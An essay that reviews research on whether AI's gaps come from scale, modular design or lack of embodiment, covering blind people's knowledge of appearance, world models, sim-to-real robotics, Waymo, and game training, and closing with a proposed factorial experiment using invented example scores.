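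Blind people seem to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than memorise what sighted people tell them. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people sorted 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings had a correlation of 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. If blind people had memorised descriptions, we would expect the groups to agree most about colour, because sighted people found it by far the easiest of the three to put into words. A blind person can infer that a bat probably has fur because it is a mammal, and probably has the shape of a bird because it flies, but can't work out in the same way that a flamingo is pink.

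Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to guess how many colours there are on objects such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's guesses correlated with a sighted group's at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's guesses. GPT-4's guesses correlated with either group's at about 0.5. Blind people explained their guesses by what an object is for, reasoning for example that bright colours hold a child's attention. GPT-4, which had never seen a manual, explained its guess about one partly by saying "Most I've seen usually have a base color".

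These studies show that language can teach people a lot about a sense they lack. They don't show that language can replace a body, because blind people still touch things, move around and act. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind people associate most kinds of word with touch more strongly than sighted people do, so touch may fill part of the gap. GPT-4 had no senses and still did fairly well, but it had read far more than any person could. Blind people learn from only a lifetime's conversation and reading, apparently because they ask why an object looks as it does. Models may be limited more by how inefficiently they learn from language than by their inability to see.

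### Learning words from a child's own view

Children's language learning is a natural place to test whether seeing reduces the need for text. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and on transcripts of what people said to the child. Training made the embeddings of a picture and an utterance more alike when the two occurred together and less alike when they didn't.

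In tests with 22 words, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, was right about 67% of the time. In a follow-up, *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake found that networks could also learn words from recordings of two other children.

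The network had no inborn knowledge of language and never acted, so some early word learning evidently requires neither. But it learned only a few concrete nouns, and a toddler does much more with a word than pick out a picture. The child's actions also shaped the network's input, since children turn towards what interests them and hold it up to their faces.

Even so, the recordings are less helpful than a collection of captioned photographs. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) found that, at home, children relatively rarely see a thing while hearing the word for it.

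Images help language models less as the amount of text grows. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) trained language models with and without pictures on datasets of different sizes. Pictures made word learning more efficient almost only when there was little text, and the benefit sometimes disappeared once the models could also learn from the surrounding words. Similarly, in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, no entry in the track for models trained on both text and images beat the organisers' baseline models. Across the competition, models that used more computation tended to score higher.

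This gives some support to defenders of scale, since enough text seems to make up for missing pictures, at least in learning words. Defenders of embodiment can reply that children never get that much text, and that current networks may be bad at using what they see. Neither experiment let the learner act, so neither shows whether acting would have helped.

### Does a good predictor have a map?

A model could answer questions about the world correctly without having a coherent picture of it. To test whether models form such a picture, researchers have trained networks on sequences from small worlds with known rules. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves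 that were legal in the new position. The network had therefore learned something about the board and used it to predict moves.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test with taxi routes in New York. Their network learned from turn-by-turn directions between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Nearly every turn it then proposed was possible. But when the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of turns, the network completed only about two-thirds of its routes. They also reconstructed the map implied by its answers and found many streets that don't exist, some passing over other streets.

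The network had learned from the shortest routes, which contain no wrong turns to recover from. A second network, trained on random routes through the same streets, handled detours much better, although it also had far more data. Neither network ever drove anywhere, so a defender of scale can argue that the remedy is broader data. A defender of embodiment can reply that a learner that acts makes its own wrong turns, as the simulated fly did.

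In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in a network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law nothing like Newton's. It had predicted the orbits without learning the law that explains them. Both networks were much smaller and narrower than the models people use, which were also trained on text about Newton's laws. Still, these experiments are a good reason not to infer an accurate world model from accurate predictions in familiar conditions.

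### Watching and acting

In a classic 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for daily sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so the two saw much the same things. The walkers learned to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid an apparent drop, but the passengers did not. They caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light. The experiment is strong evidence that animals learn to guide their movements by moving, but it provides little evidence about whether they need to move to know what objects are.

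For language models, the closest test is Animal-AI, a simulated arena based on laboratory experiments with animals. The player has to collect coloured balls by going round walls, remembering balls that have rolled out of sight or using a tool. *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 59 children aged 6 to 10 on the same 40 tasks. The models passed some of the simplest tasks and very few of the harder ones, and the children did clearly better. A worked example in the instructions made little difference.

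The comparison was unfair to the models. They could give only 30 short scripts of commands per task and saw a single picture after each script, so a model that turned all the way around could miss a ball it had passed halfway. The children controlled their movement continuously and could learn from one task to the next.

All three models are also more than two years old. Since then, models have gone from failing the ARC-AGI-3 games to using fewer moves than most people, so the children's lead may well have shrunk. But success in those turn-based games doesn't show that a model could steer around the arena.

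### Whether children simply start with more

Children may do better because they begin life with useful expectations. Psychologists use the term *core knowledge* for a basic understanding of objects, actions, number, space and social relations that appears very early in childhood. Researchers disagree about whether it is inborn or learned very quickly. Newly hatched chicks provide some of the best evidence that part of it can be inborn. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) found that chicks with no experience of hidden objects searched for a missing object behind a screen large enough to hide it, and not behind one that was too small.

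Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that AI systems can solve hard problems yet fail easy ones because they lack core knowledge. People build complex abilities on simple ones, but models can acquire the complex ones directly from text, which may be why small changes to a task can make them fail. In tests that Luo and colleagues describe, GPT-4o did nearly as well as people at understanding intentions, which children learn at about six or seven. But it did badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can reportedly do at three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

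If that pattern continued in the models of 2026, it would count against the scaling explanation. It would give little support to the embodiment explanation, because Luo and colleagues don't think the models need a body. They see nothing in the design of current models that rules out core knowledge, and they propose teaching it with large amounts of synthetic data based on psychologists' experiments.

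Experiments with video suggest that some knowledge of the world can be learned by watching. Piloto and colleagues (2022) trained a network on simple animations and measured its prediction error when, for example, an object vanished behind a screen. After as little as 28 hours of video, the network predicted that objects would persist, but only when its designers had built in a separate representation for each object. This supports the view that children benefit from built-in structure.

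Garrido and colleagues (2025) then obtained similar results without any built-in objects. Their network was Meta's V-JEPA, a version of LeCun's JEPA that learns from ordinary videos. It told possible from impossible events 98% of the time on one established test, and did better than chance even after training on only a week of video. They concluded that core knowledge does not have to be inborn. But later that year Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complicated scenes. Most models did no better than guessing on it, while people were almost always right.

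Inborn expectations could therefore explain much of a child's head start, but engineers don't have to copy them exactly as they evolved. They can build in a representation of objects, or train a system on enough video for one to form, and neither method requires a body. However, neither has yet produced a system that recognises impossible events as reliably as people do. Picking up a mug is also much harder than recognising that it shouldn't pass through a table, because picking it up depends on forces that video doesn't record.

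## Does what is learned in simulation carry over to the real world and to other tasks?

Unlike video, a simulator can give a learner data on how hard a virtual hand is pressing on a mug. But it calculates that force from a simplified model, so a skill that works perfectly in simulation can fail on a real robot. The *sim-to-real gap* is the drop in performance when a skill moves from simulation to a real robot. If a robot climbs a staircase in 100% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones, the gap is 20 percentage points.

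The case for simulated embodiment depends on physical skills carrying over from simulation to the real world with little loss. A lack of simulated experience can also explain the gaps in office work or research only if such experience improves tasks that don't involve a body.

### What simulators get wrong

Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) that real materials deform under pressure and that a surface can alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computation, most simulators use rigid shapes and simple friction rules. Training can make the problem worse, because a controller may learn to depend on the simulator's mistakes. If simulated fingers never slip, for example, a robot may learn a pinch that is too light to hold a real mug.

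Simulated sensors and motors often work better than real ones. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, points out that simulators often supply the exact position of every object and joint, while a real robot has to estimate these positions. Real motors also respond less cleanly than simulated ones. But simulated contact is so crude that robots trained on it don't learn to use touch well.

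Delays cause a different kind of failure, in which the robot carries out a correct plan in the wrong place or at the wrong time. A robot walking at one metre per second moves three centimetres in 30 milliseconds. On the hardest simulated stairs in *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot's 22-centimetre foot had a margin of only three centimetres, so even a short delay could matter.

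Simulators often leave out other causes of failure entirely. Aljalbout and colleagues mention batteries that weaken under load, parts that wear out and people who behave unpredictably. The simulator's test of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that gets full marks for pushing a part to the right depth, although the part would not have held in a real fixture.

Engineers can correct some of these errors by sending the same commands to the real and the simulated robot and adjusting the simulator until both respond alike. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot copy reality perfectly and does not need to, because a skill can still transfer if it tolerates the remaining differences.

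### Training in many slightly wrong worlds

*Domain randomisation* is the best-known way to build in that tolerance. Instead of guessing the right friction, mass or delay, engineers train the controller in many simulated worlds with different values. Training then looks for the parameters θ with the highest average score:

J(θ) = [R(θ, ξ₁) + R(θ, ξ₂) + … + R(θ, ξ_n)] / n

Each ξ is one set of simulator settings, and R is the controller's score in that world.

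Suppose a robot must lift a paper cup that weighs 3 newtons by squeezing it between two fingers. The grip holds if 2 × friction × squeeze is at least 3. A squeeze of more than 6 newtons crushes the cup, and the robot earns slightly more reward for a gentler grip.

| Squeeze | Friction 0.3 | Friction 0.5 | Friction 0.75 | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 newtons | Drops | Drops | Holds | 33% |
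| 3 newtons | Drops | Holds | Holds | 67% |
| 5 newtons | Holds | Holds | Holds | 100% |

In a simulator with friction fixed at 0.5, the robot would learn to squeeze with 3 newtons and would drop a slightly more slippery real cup. If it trained on all three friction values, it would learn to squeeze with 5 newtons. But if some cups had a friction of 0.2, they would need 7.5 newtons, which would crush them. No squeeze would then work for every cup, and if such cups were rare, training for the best average result would produce a robot that fails on them.

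Randomisation also varies only what the designers chose to vary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested a humanoid on a gym mat six centimetres thick. The controllers trained with ordinary domain randomisation all fell, while those trained with disturbances added to the forces at the joints crossed the mat every time. Varying a robot's mass on a rigid floor doesn't simulate a soft one, but general disturbances at the joints seem to have prepared the robot for it.

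### OpenAI's robot hand

In a well-known early demonstration in 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of target positions. The real hand reached a median of 13 targets in a row when training used randomisation, and zero when it did not.

In 2019 OpenAI used the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Training started in one simulated world, and a program widened the range of settings whenever the controller could handle the current range. This took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. On the real hand, the controller completed 60% of attempts at scrambles that needed 15 turns, and 20% at the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A conventional program worked out which face to turn, and sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, so the network only had to control the fingers.

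The hand also kept working when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, although its training had included neither. But the method needed thousands of years of practice and still failed at most of the hardest scrambles, so it hasn't closed the gap in sample efficiency. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2021 and concentrated on areas where it had more data.

### Walking transfers better than handling

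By 2026, many groups could train a walking controller in simulation and run it on a real robot without further training. The table gives results from *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026) and *LoComposition* (2026), which tested a four-legged robot. The last two rows are from *Zero-HLM* (2026), in which a humanoid had to walk to a table and then handle an object.

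| Source | Test on the real robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Hiking in the Wild* | Climbing stairs | 10 of 10 |
| *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion* | Stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams | 37 of 40 |
| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Single obstacles | 29 of 30 |
| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Mixed courses without a reset | 4 of 5 |
| *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors* | Obstacle heights outside the training range | 13 of 15 |
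| *LoComposition* | Platforms of 10 and 20 cm, then a ramp | 4 of 5 |
| *Zero-HLM* | Walking and handling, standard layout | 43% |
| *Zero-HLM* | Walking and handling, changed layouts | 69% |

Most of these tests are small, and a robot that fails one time in five will still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. But the walking results are consistent across several robots, and some groups have also tried long outdoor walks. Yu and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated humanoids at once on a single graphics card, and their real robot then walked 1.3 kilometres in about 40 minutes.

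Doing better in simulation doesn't always mean doing better in reality. In *Hiking in the Wild*, two controllers both climbed the simulated stairs every time, but on the real stairs one succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts and the other in 8. The second had also placed its feet less well in simulation, a difference the success rate didn't show. More troublingly, in *LoComposition* a controller that mastered harder terrain in simulation failed all five attempts at the real course, while one that had also learned to save energy completed four. The controller that failed exceeded the robot's operating limits far more often.

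Walking probably transfers better than handling objects because its conditions vary less. Engineers know the robot's body well, most floors are stiff, and the robot can correct a slightly misplaced step with the next one. Objects differ in shape, weight and surface, and a small error in grip can make them move unexpectedly. Handling also relies on touch, which simulators reproduce badly.

Simulation can still help robots learn to handle objects, because it makes large numbers of varied demonstrations much easier to produce. *Zero-HLM* further trained GR00T N1.7, a general robot model from Nvidia. With 100 demonstrations, the model succeeded about as often whether they were simulated or real. In five changed layouts, a version trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for a version trained on 100 real ones. The version trained in simulation had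 both more demonstrations and more varied ones, so a simulated demonstration is not necessarily better than a real one.

### Collecting real data instead

Defenders of scale can answer that robots need more recordings of real work, as language models needed more text, and there is now good evidence for this too. In 2024, Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations of simple tasks, such as pouring water, and trained robots on them. The robots' success in new places improved roughly along a power law as the number of training places and objects grew, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With data from 32 places, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places with new objects.

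Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, found something similar in 2025 with its model π0.5, which can tidy kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. Performance rose with the number of homes in the training data, and after about 100 homes the model did roughly as well as one trained in the test homes. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first training phase showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots and the web.

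Other groups have used much more data. Generalist, another robotics company, reported in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, and that prediction error fell along a power law. RoboJEPA's error had also fallen smoothly with computation, which suggests that robot models can follow scaling laws too, although lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will wash dishes well.

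Video of people might supply even more data. Kareer and colleagues found in 2025 that such videos helped a robot model only after it had trained on a wide enough variety of robot data. The videos then nearly doubled the robot's performance in situations that appeared only in them. This roughly fits Branwen's scaling hypothesis, since broad training made a new source of experience useful.

These robots learned mainly from recordings of actions they had not chosen themselves. This is evidence against the strong claim that a learner must control its own body to acquire physical skill. A learner may still need data about bodies, which the recordings provided.

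### Mixing simulated and real data

Companies don't have to choose between the two kinds of data. A common method is to train on both and set how much each counts:

L = α × L_real + (1 − α) × L_sim

L_real is the average error on real demonstrations, L_sim is the average error on simulated ones, and α is the weight given to the real data. A laboratory with 50 real and 950 simulated demonstrations would have α = 0.05 if every demonstration counted equally. The laboratory can raise α to keep the simulated demonstrations from dominating the real ones.

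In 2025, Adam Wei and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology varied the amounts of real and simulated data used to train a robot that pushes a T-shaped block into position. Adding simulated data helped a lot when real data was scarce. Further simulated data eventually stopped helping, but performance levelled off at a higher point when there was more real data. Also in 2025, Maddukuri and colleagues reported that adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38% across their tasks.

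Adam Wei and colleagues also found that accurate physics seemed to matter more for this task than realistic images. Some visual difference between simulation and reality even helped, and the best controllers had learned to tell the two apart. A plausible reason is that a block slides differently in each, so a controller does better if it can recognise which one it is in. These findings support the embodied view's emphasis on physical fidelity, but not the hope that simulation could replace real experience.

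### What the designers left out

The most systematic objection to relying on simulators comes from Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*. They start with the reliability of long tasks. If each step of a task succeeds with probability δ, independently of the others, then

P(all k steps succeed) = δ^k

An agent that has a 90% chance of completing each step correctly will finish a six-step task only 53% of the time. One paper concludes that AI agents need environments that respond predictably and whose results someone can check. Its main example is a commercial purchasing platform, where someone can check whether a payment cleared or a delivery arrived.

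Ding and Wang accept that simulation has worked for OpenAI's hand and for walking robots, but give three reasons why it isn't enough:

- A simulator can produce only the situations that its physics engine and its library of objects allow, while the real world keeps producing situations that no designer foresaw.
- The simulator judges success by its own physics, so errors come to light only in expensive real trials.
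- The designers have to specify the reward, and a learner can exploit a badly specified one. In a real market, the system can observe the outcome.

The second objection is strong, as the badly fitted part and the four-legged robot show. The third is less convincing, because someone still has to decide which real outcomes count. The proposed alternative also solves a different problem, since a purchasing platform can't teach a robot how hard to squeeze a cup. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs such platforms. However, they don't claim that commerce is the right environment for every ability, and they consider simulation a useful complement.

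People who build learned simulators have the best reply to the first objection. A model that learns from recordings isn't limited to an engineer's library of objects, and each new recording can add something nobody had thought to program. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) argues, as LeCun does, that such a model needs to predict only what matters for a decision, such as whether a hand will touch a glass. O'Brien quotes Hebert's view that world models could be a faster and cheaper route to capable robots.

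Learned simulators are limited by what their recordings contain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models still fail at spatial reasoning, contact prediction and physical consistency. These failures matter most for handling objects, where transfer is already weakest. If the same model both generates the situation and evaluates the result, Ding and Wang's second objection still applies.

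A different reply is that a robot doesn't need to have practised every situation. OpenAI's hand worked in a rubber glove, and the humanoid with disturbed joints crossed the soft mat. But both cases involved a physical disturbance, which a robot can recover from by adjusting its movements, without understanding the cause.

### Waymo and the closed road

Driverless cars show how well this approach can work outside a laboratory and where it has trouble. Waymo says its software has driven billions of simulated miles. In February 2026 it introduced a learned simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would register. The simulator could create scenes that Waymo's cars had almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

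Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. We can't credit this to simulation alone, since Waymo also uses detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and a vast amount of real driving data. Driving also avoids most of the physical contact that is hardest to simulate, because a car that is working properly touches almost nothing except the road.

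That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides across the country, though its cars kept running on city streets.

A road closure is much more common than an elephant, but a driver has to work out what the people who closed the road want. We don't know whether Waymo had simulated similar closures. If it hadn't, its designers had missed something ordinary, as Ding and Wang would expect. If it had, the simulated people may have behaved too simply, or the practice may not have carried over to real roads. Either way, realistic behaviour by other agents seems to have mattered more here than better pictures or physics.

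### Do games improve mathematics?

The stronger claim for simulated experience is that it helps with tasks outside the physical world. SIMA 2's scores in mathematics, science and coding fell after Google DeepMind trained it on video games. Imitating recorded play lowered the mathematics score by about 25%. Reinforcement learning then recovered part of that loss, but science and coding scores fell a little further.

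Learning from rewards also worked better than imitation in other experiments. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two simple games. In Snake, it had to name the best and worst next moves on a given board. In the other, it had to say whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After reinforcement learning on both, its average on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, and its average on two geometry tests rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. Imitation training on the Snake data lowered both averages.

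The gain came from the games' content, because rewarding the model for matching random moves produced almost no gain. But the experiment gives little support to the embodied view. Xie and colleagues took the Snake positions from games that another program had played, so the model's answers did not change what it saw next. Most of the gain from Snake also remained when the model received only a written description of the board. Across mathematics, geometry and questions about simple 3D scenes, the model's average score rose from 49.1% to 59.6% with text alone and to 62.3% with pictures.

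The model also scored 28.7 percentage points higher in geometry than one trained on mathematics, but that gap may overstate its advantage. The mathematics model scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the untrained model had scored 45.6%. That drop may come from how the mathematics model gave its answers rather than from weaker geometry.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *GlyphBench*, and in their games the model's moves did change what it saw. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 games drawn with text symbols. For comparison, they trained copies the same way on 100 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems. All the models then attempted 3,100 unfamiliar problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of logic, algebra and other puzzles.

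| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The game-trained model's advantage over the mathematics-trained model was small, and it reversed when answers were limited to a shorter length. Part of the game-trained model's improvement over the original model may have come from finishing more answers, since the share that reached the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. Its score on competition mathematics barely changed, from 78.6% before training on games to 78.4% after, and the changes in programming were inconclusive. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested only one trained version of the model, so another training run could give somewhat different results.

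A simulated world isn't necessary for this kind of improvement. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model solved 36% of very hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts after a training stage that used only logic puzzles, up from 16% before it. The improvement may come from practice on many problems with checkable answers, which both puzzles and games provide. That would fit the scaling explanation, since games would then be one more source of synthetic data.

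Training a model for physical tasks can leave its other abilities intact. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason about robot tasks while its scores on general vision tests stayed nearly the same. Its scores on two tests that include science questions even improved slightly. This suggests that SIMA 2's losses came from its particular training and were avoidable, even for a model learning to act.

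In the most direct test of the embodied view, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) expected that models would need to interact with a simulated environment to learn general physical rules. The models, including those that learned by interacting, improved at the task they practised but did not reliably improve at related tasks, even when those tasks looked similar and followed the same physical principles. Acting in a simulator may still teach a robot to walk, but it did not give these models the general understanding of physics that was supposed to be its advantage over watching.

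## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The Remote Labor Index and the ARC-AGI games showed that a leading AI system's success is weak evidence about which explanation is right, because scale, training data, architecture and harness usually change together. Making or not making each of these four changes gives 16 combinations, and comparing the old system with the new one tests only two of them.

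Multiplying the effects of separate changes can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without improvements that researchers have made over the years, and measured how much computation each improvement saved. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9.

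Robotics has the same problem. *WorldOracle* (2026) compares the predictions of robot world models with what real robots did. One model scored 78.7 on whether contact happens in the right place, and another scored 51.6. But the models also differ in architecture, training data, the robots they trained on and how they represent actions, so *WorldOracle* presents its results as patterns and hypotheses, not proven causes.

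### Four systems at four scales

In a better experiment, researchers would build four systems from scratch, two with built-in modules and two without. Within each pair, one system would learn by acting in a simulated world and the other from a recording of the same experience. Researchers would repeat this with 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations per system, with five runs of each system at each scale, starting from different random parameters. The 80 runs would take about 2.2 × 10^22 operations, roughly 0.2% of what the largest language models of 2024 used, although tuning would add to the total.

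All the systems would read the same text. The simulated world would be a house containing many kinds of objects and simulated people who talk and have wishes of their own. The modular systems would have separate parts for perception, prediction, memory and planning. Their designers would decide what passes between the parts, but training would determine what each part learns. The monolithic systems would be ordinary transformers with the same senses and an equally long record of the past, so that forgetting wouldn't put them at a disadvantage.

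The computation budget has to include running the simulator, and for systems that learn from a recording, it should include the simulation that produced the recording. The systems also have to get equal computation at test time. If the modular system's planner searches through a thousand possible actions, the monolithic system should get as much computation for reasoning as that search uses.

It may be impossible to hold computation, data and parameter count equal at once. In the symmetry experiments by Brehmer and colleagues, the equivariant transformer used about 61 operations per parameter for each piece of training data, while the standard one used 6. With equal parameters and data, the equivariant transformer would have needed about ten times as much computation. The best model size also grew faster for the equivariant transformer. With ten times the computation, it was nearly five times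 as large, compared with about twice as large for the standard one.

The fairest solution is to give every design the same amount of computation and the same information, and let each use the model size that suits it best. Researchers should also report training time, because it differed by up to a factor of ten between models with the same operation count in those experiments.

### Making the recording a fair substitute

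The recording must contain everything the acting system sensed, every command it gave its body and every reward it received. The commands matter because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, different actions can produce similar outcomes. A system that saw only the images would have to guess which action had caused each change.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) have already run something close to this half of the experiment in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They trained agents on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple games. One agent learned by acting. A "tandem" agent learned from the same data in the same order, and differed only in its random starting parameters. A "passive" agent had all of that data from the start. Both generally did worse than the agent that acted.

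The likely reason is that each agent practised inside its own world model and could learn to exploit that model's mistakes. When the acting agent tried a plan that relied on such a mistake in the simulator, the plan failed and the failure corrected the model. The other two agents never got this correction. But passive agents' performance usually recovered when they collected only about 6% to 10% of the data themselves.

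Better recordings also helped. Chen and colleagues had some acting agents explore out of curiosity instead of pursuing the task. Passive agents trained on those recordings generally outperformed the agents that had made them, although on two hard tasks, recordings of pure exploration were much less useful than recordings of agents working on the task. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) found that a better way of choosing the recorded actions could help as much as tripling the number of samples.

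An hour of one recording can teach much more than an hour of another. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) notes that a learner limited to passive data may get uninformative examples, which acting can help avoid. The experiment should therefore include an extra system, at one or two scales, that learns from a recording of broad exploration. If it matches the acting system, the benefit of acting came from better data. If the acting system stays ahead, learners probably need to make and correct their own mistakes.

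Each system that learns from a recording should get one made by an acting system of the same design and size. Otherwise a modular system might have to learn from the habits of a monolithic one. Swapping recordings between modular and monolithic systems of the same size would show how much this matters. Chen and colleagues' agents all had a separate world model and a separate part for choosing actions, so the study couldn't test this, and its results don't show whether a monolithic system gains as much from acting as a modular one.

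### What each side should expect

After training, every system would attempt unfamiliar tasks of three kinds. The physical tasks would involve new objects, such as a jug with an odd handle. In the linguistic tasks, the system would learn invented words from a few uses and follow instructions that combine them. The abstract tasks would be puzzles and turn-based games with new rules. Some tasks of each kind should allow repeated attempts, to measure how quickly the system improves. The tasks must be easy enough for the smallest systems to score above chance and hard enough that the largest don't approach 100%. People should attempt them too, to show how much of the gap between AI and human performance each factor closes.

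| Measurement | If scale is what is missing | If modules are missing | If simulated embodiment is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation | Large gains on all three kinds of task | Smaller gains without modules, especially on new combinations | Small gains on physical tasks for systems that learn from recordings |
| Built-in modules | A small advantage that shrinks with scale | A large advantage that lasts or grows | A small advantage |
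| Acting instead of a recording | A small advantage that shrinks with scale | A small advantage | A large advantage that lasts, at least on physical tasks |
| Modules and acting together | About the sum of the two separate gains | Possibly more than the sum | Possibly more than the sum |

The last row is the least useful for choosing between modules and embodiment, since either side could count a combined gain as support. Comparing results across different kinds of task is more useful. If acting helped only with physical tasks, embodiment could explain why robots struggle in kitchens, but the result would weaken the stronger claim that general intelligence requires a body.

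### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose the systems completed the following percentages of the unfamiliar physical tasks. All these scores are invented.

| Operations | Monolithic, recording (a) | Modular, recording (b) | Monolithic, acting (c) | Modular, acting (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 20 | 30 | 22 | 36 |
| 10^19 | 32 | 40 | 37 | 49 |
| 10^20 | 44 | 50 | 52 | 62 |
| 10^21 | 56 | 60 | 67 | 75 |

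The effect of modules is the average gain from adding them, with and without acting. The effect of acting works the same way. The interaction is how much more modules help a system that acts than one that learns from a recording:

modules = [(b − a) + (d − c)] / 2

acting = [(c − a) + (d − b)] / 2

interaction = (d − c) − (b − a)

At 10^18 operations, modules add 10 points to the system that learns from a recording and 14 to the one that acts, so their effect is 12 and the interaction is 4. Acting adds 2 points without modules and 6 with them, for an effect of 4. The same calculation at the other scales gives:

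| Operations | Average score | Effect of modules | Effect of acting | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 27 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^19 | 39.5 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 10^20 | 52 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 10^21 | 64.5 | 6 | 13 | 4 |

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the average score by 12.5 points, lowers the effect of modules by 2 points and raises the effect of acting by 3. Defenders of scale would be right that computation helps everywhere and that modules matter less as systems grow, but wrong about acting, whose effect increases.

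Points can be converted into equivalent increases in computation to make the gains easier to compare. In this example, the monolithic system that learns from a recording gains 12 points from each tenfold increase in computation. At 10^18 operations, modules add 10 points, equivalent to multiplying the computation by 10^(10/12), or about 6.8. At 10^20 operations, they add 6 points, and the equivalent multiple falls to about 3.2. Over the same range, the multiple for acting rises from about 1.5 to 4.6.

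Chance could produce some of these differences. Suppose each score in the first table has a standard error of 2 points, meaning that it would typically vary by about that much if researchers repeated the experiment. The effect of modules at each scale would also have a standard error of 2 points, but the interaction would have one of 4, so an interaction of 4 points at one scale could easily be luck. Averaging over all four scales lowers the interaction's standard error to 2, but the result is still borderline. The rise in the effect of acting is more than three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance. Testing whether modules and acting help each other would require many more runs.

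### Three published proposals

Existing proposals are less ambitious, but some would be cheaper to carry out. At the end of *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee suggests measuring the difference in error between a language model and a network built for the task:

Δ(c) = L_general(c) − L_specialised(c)

Here c stands for the complexity of the task's structure. The tasks would follow known rules, such as that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The experiment would compare a specialised network with a language model given each problem in four forms: as plain text, with the rule stated, with worked examples, and in a standard format that loses no information. If the language model still did badly with the standard format, lost information couldn't be the reason.

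Rezaee's main measure is whether the model follows the rule, which accuracy alone can hide. For a rule about order, it is

max |f(x) − f(π(x))|

where f is the model's answer, x is the input and π is any reordering of it. If a model adds up a shopping list and gets £40, then gets £43 after someone shuffles the items, the violation is at least 3. Only two papers in Rezaee's review used this measure.

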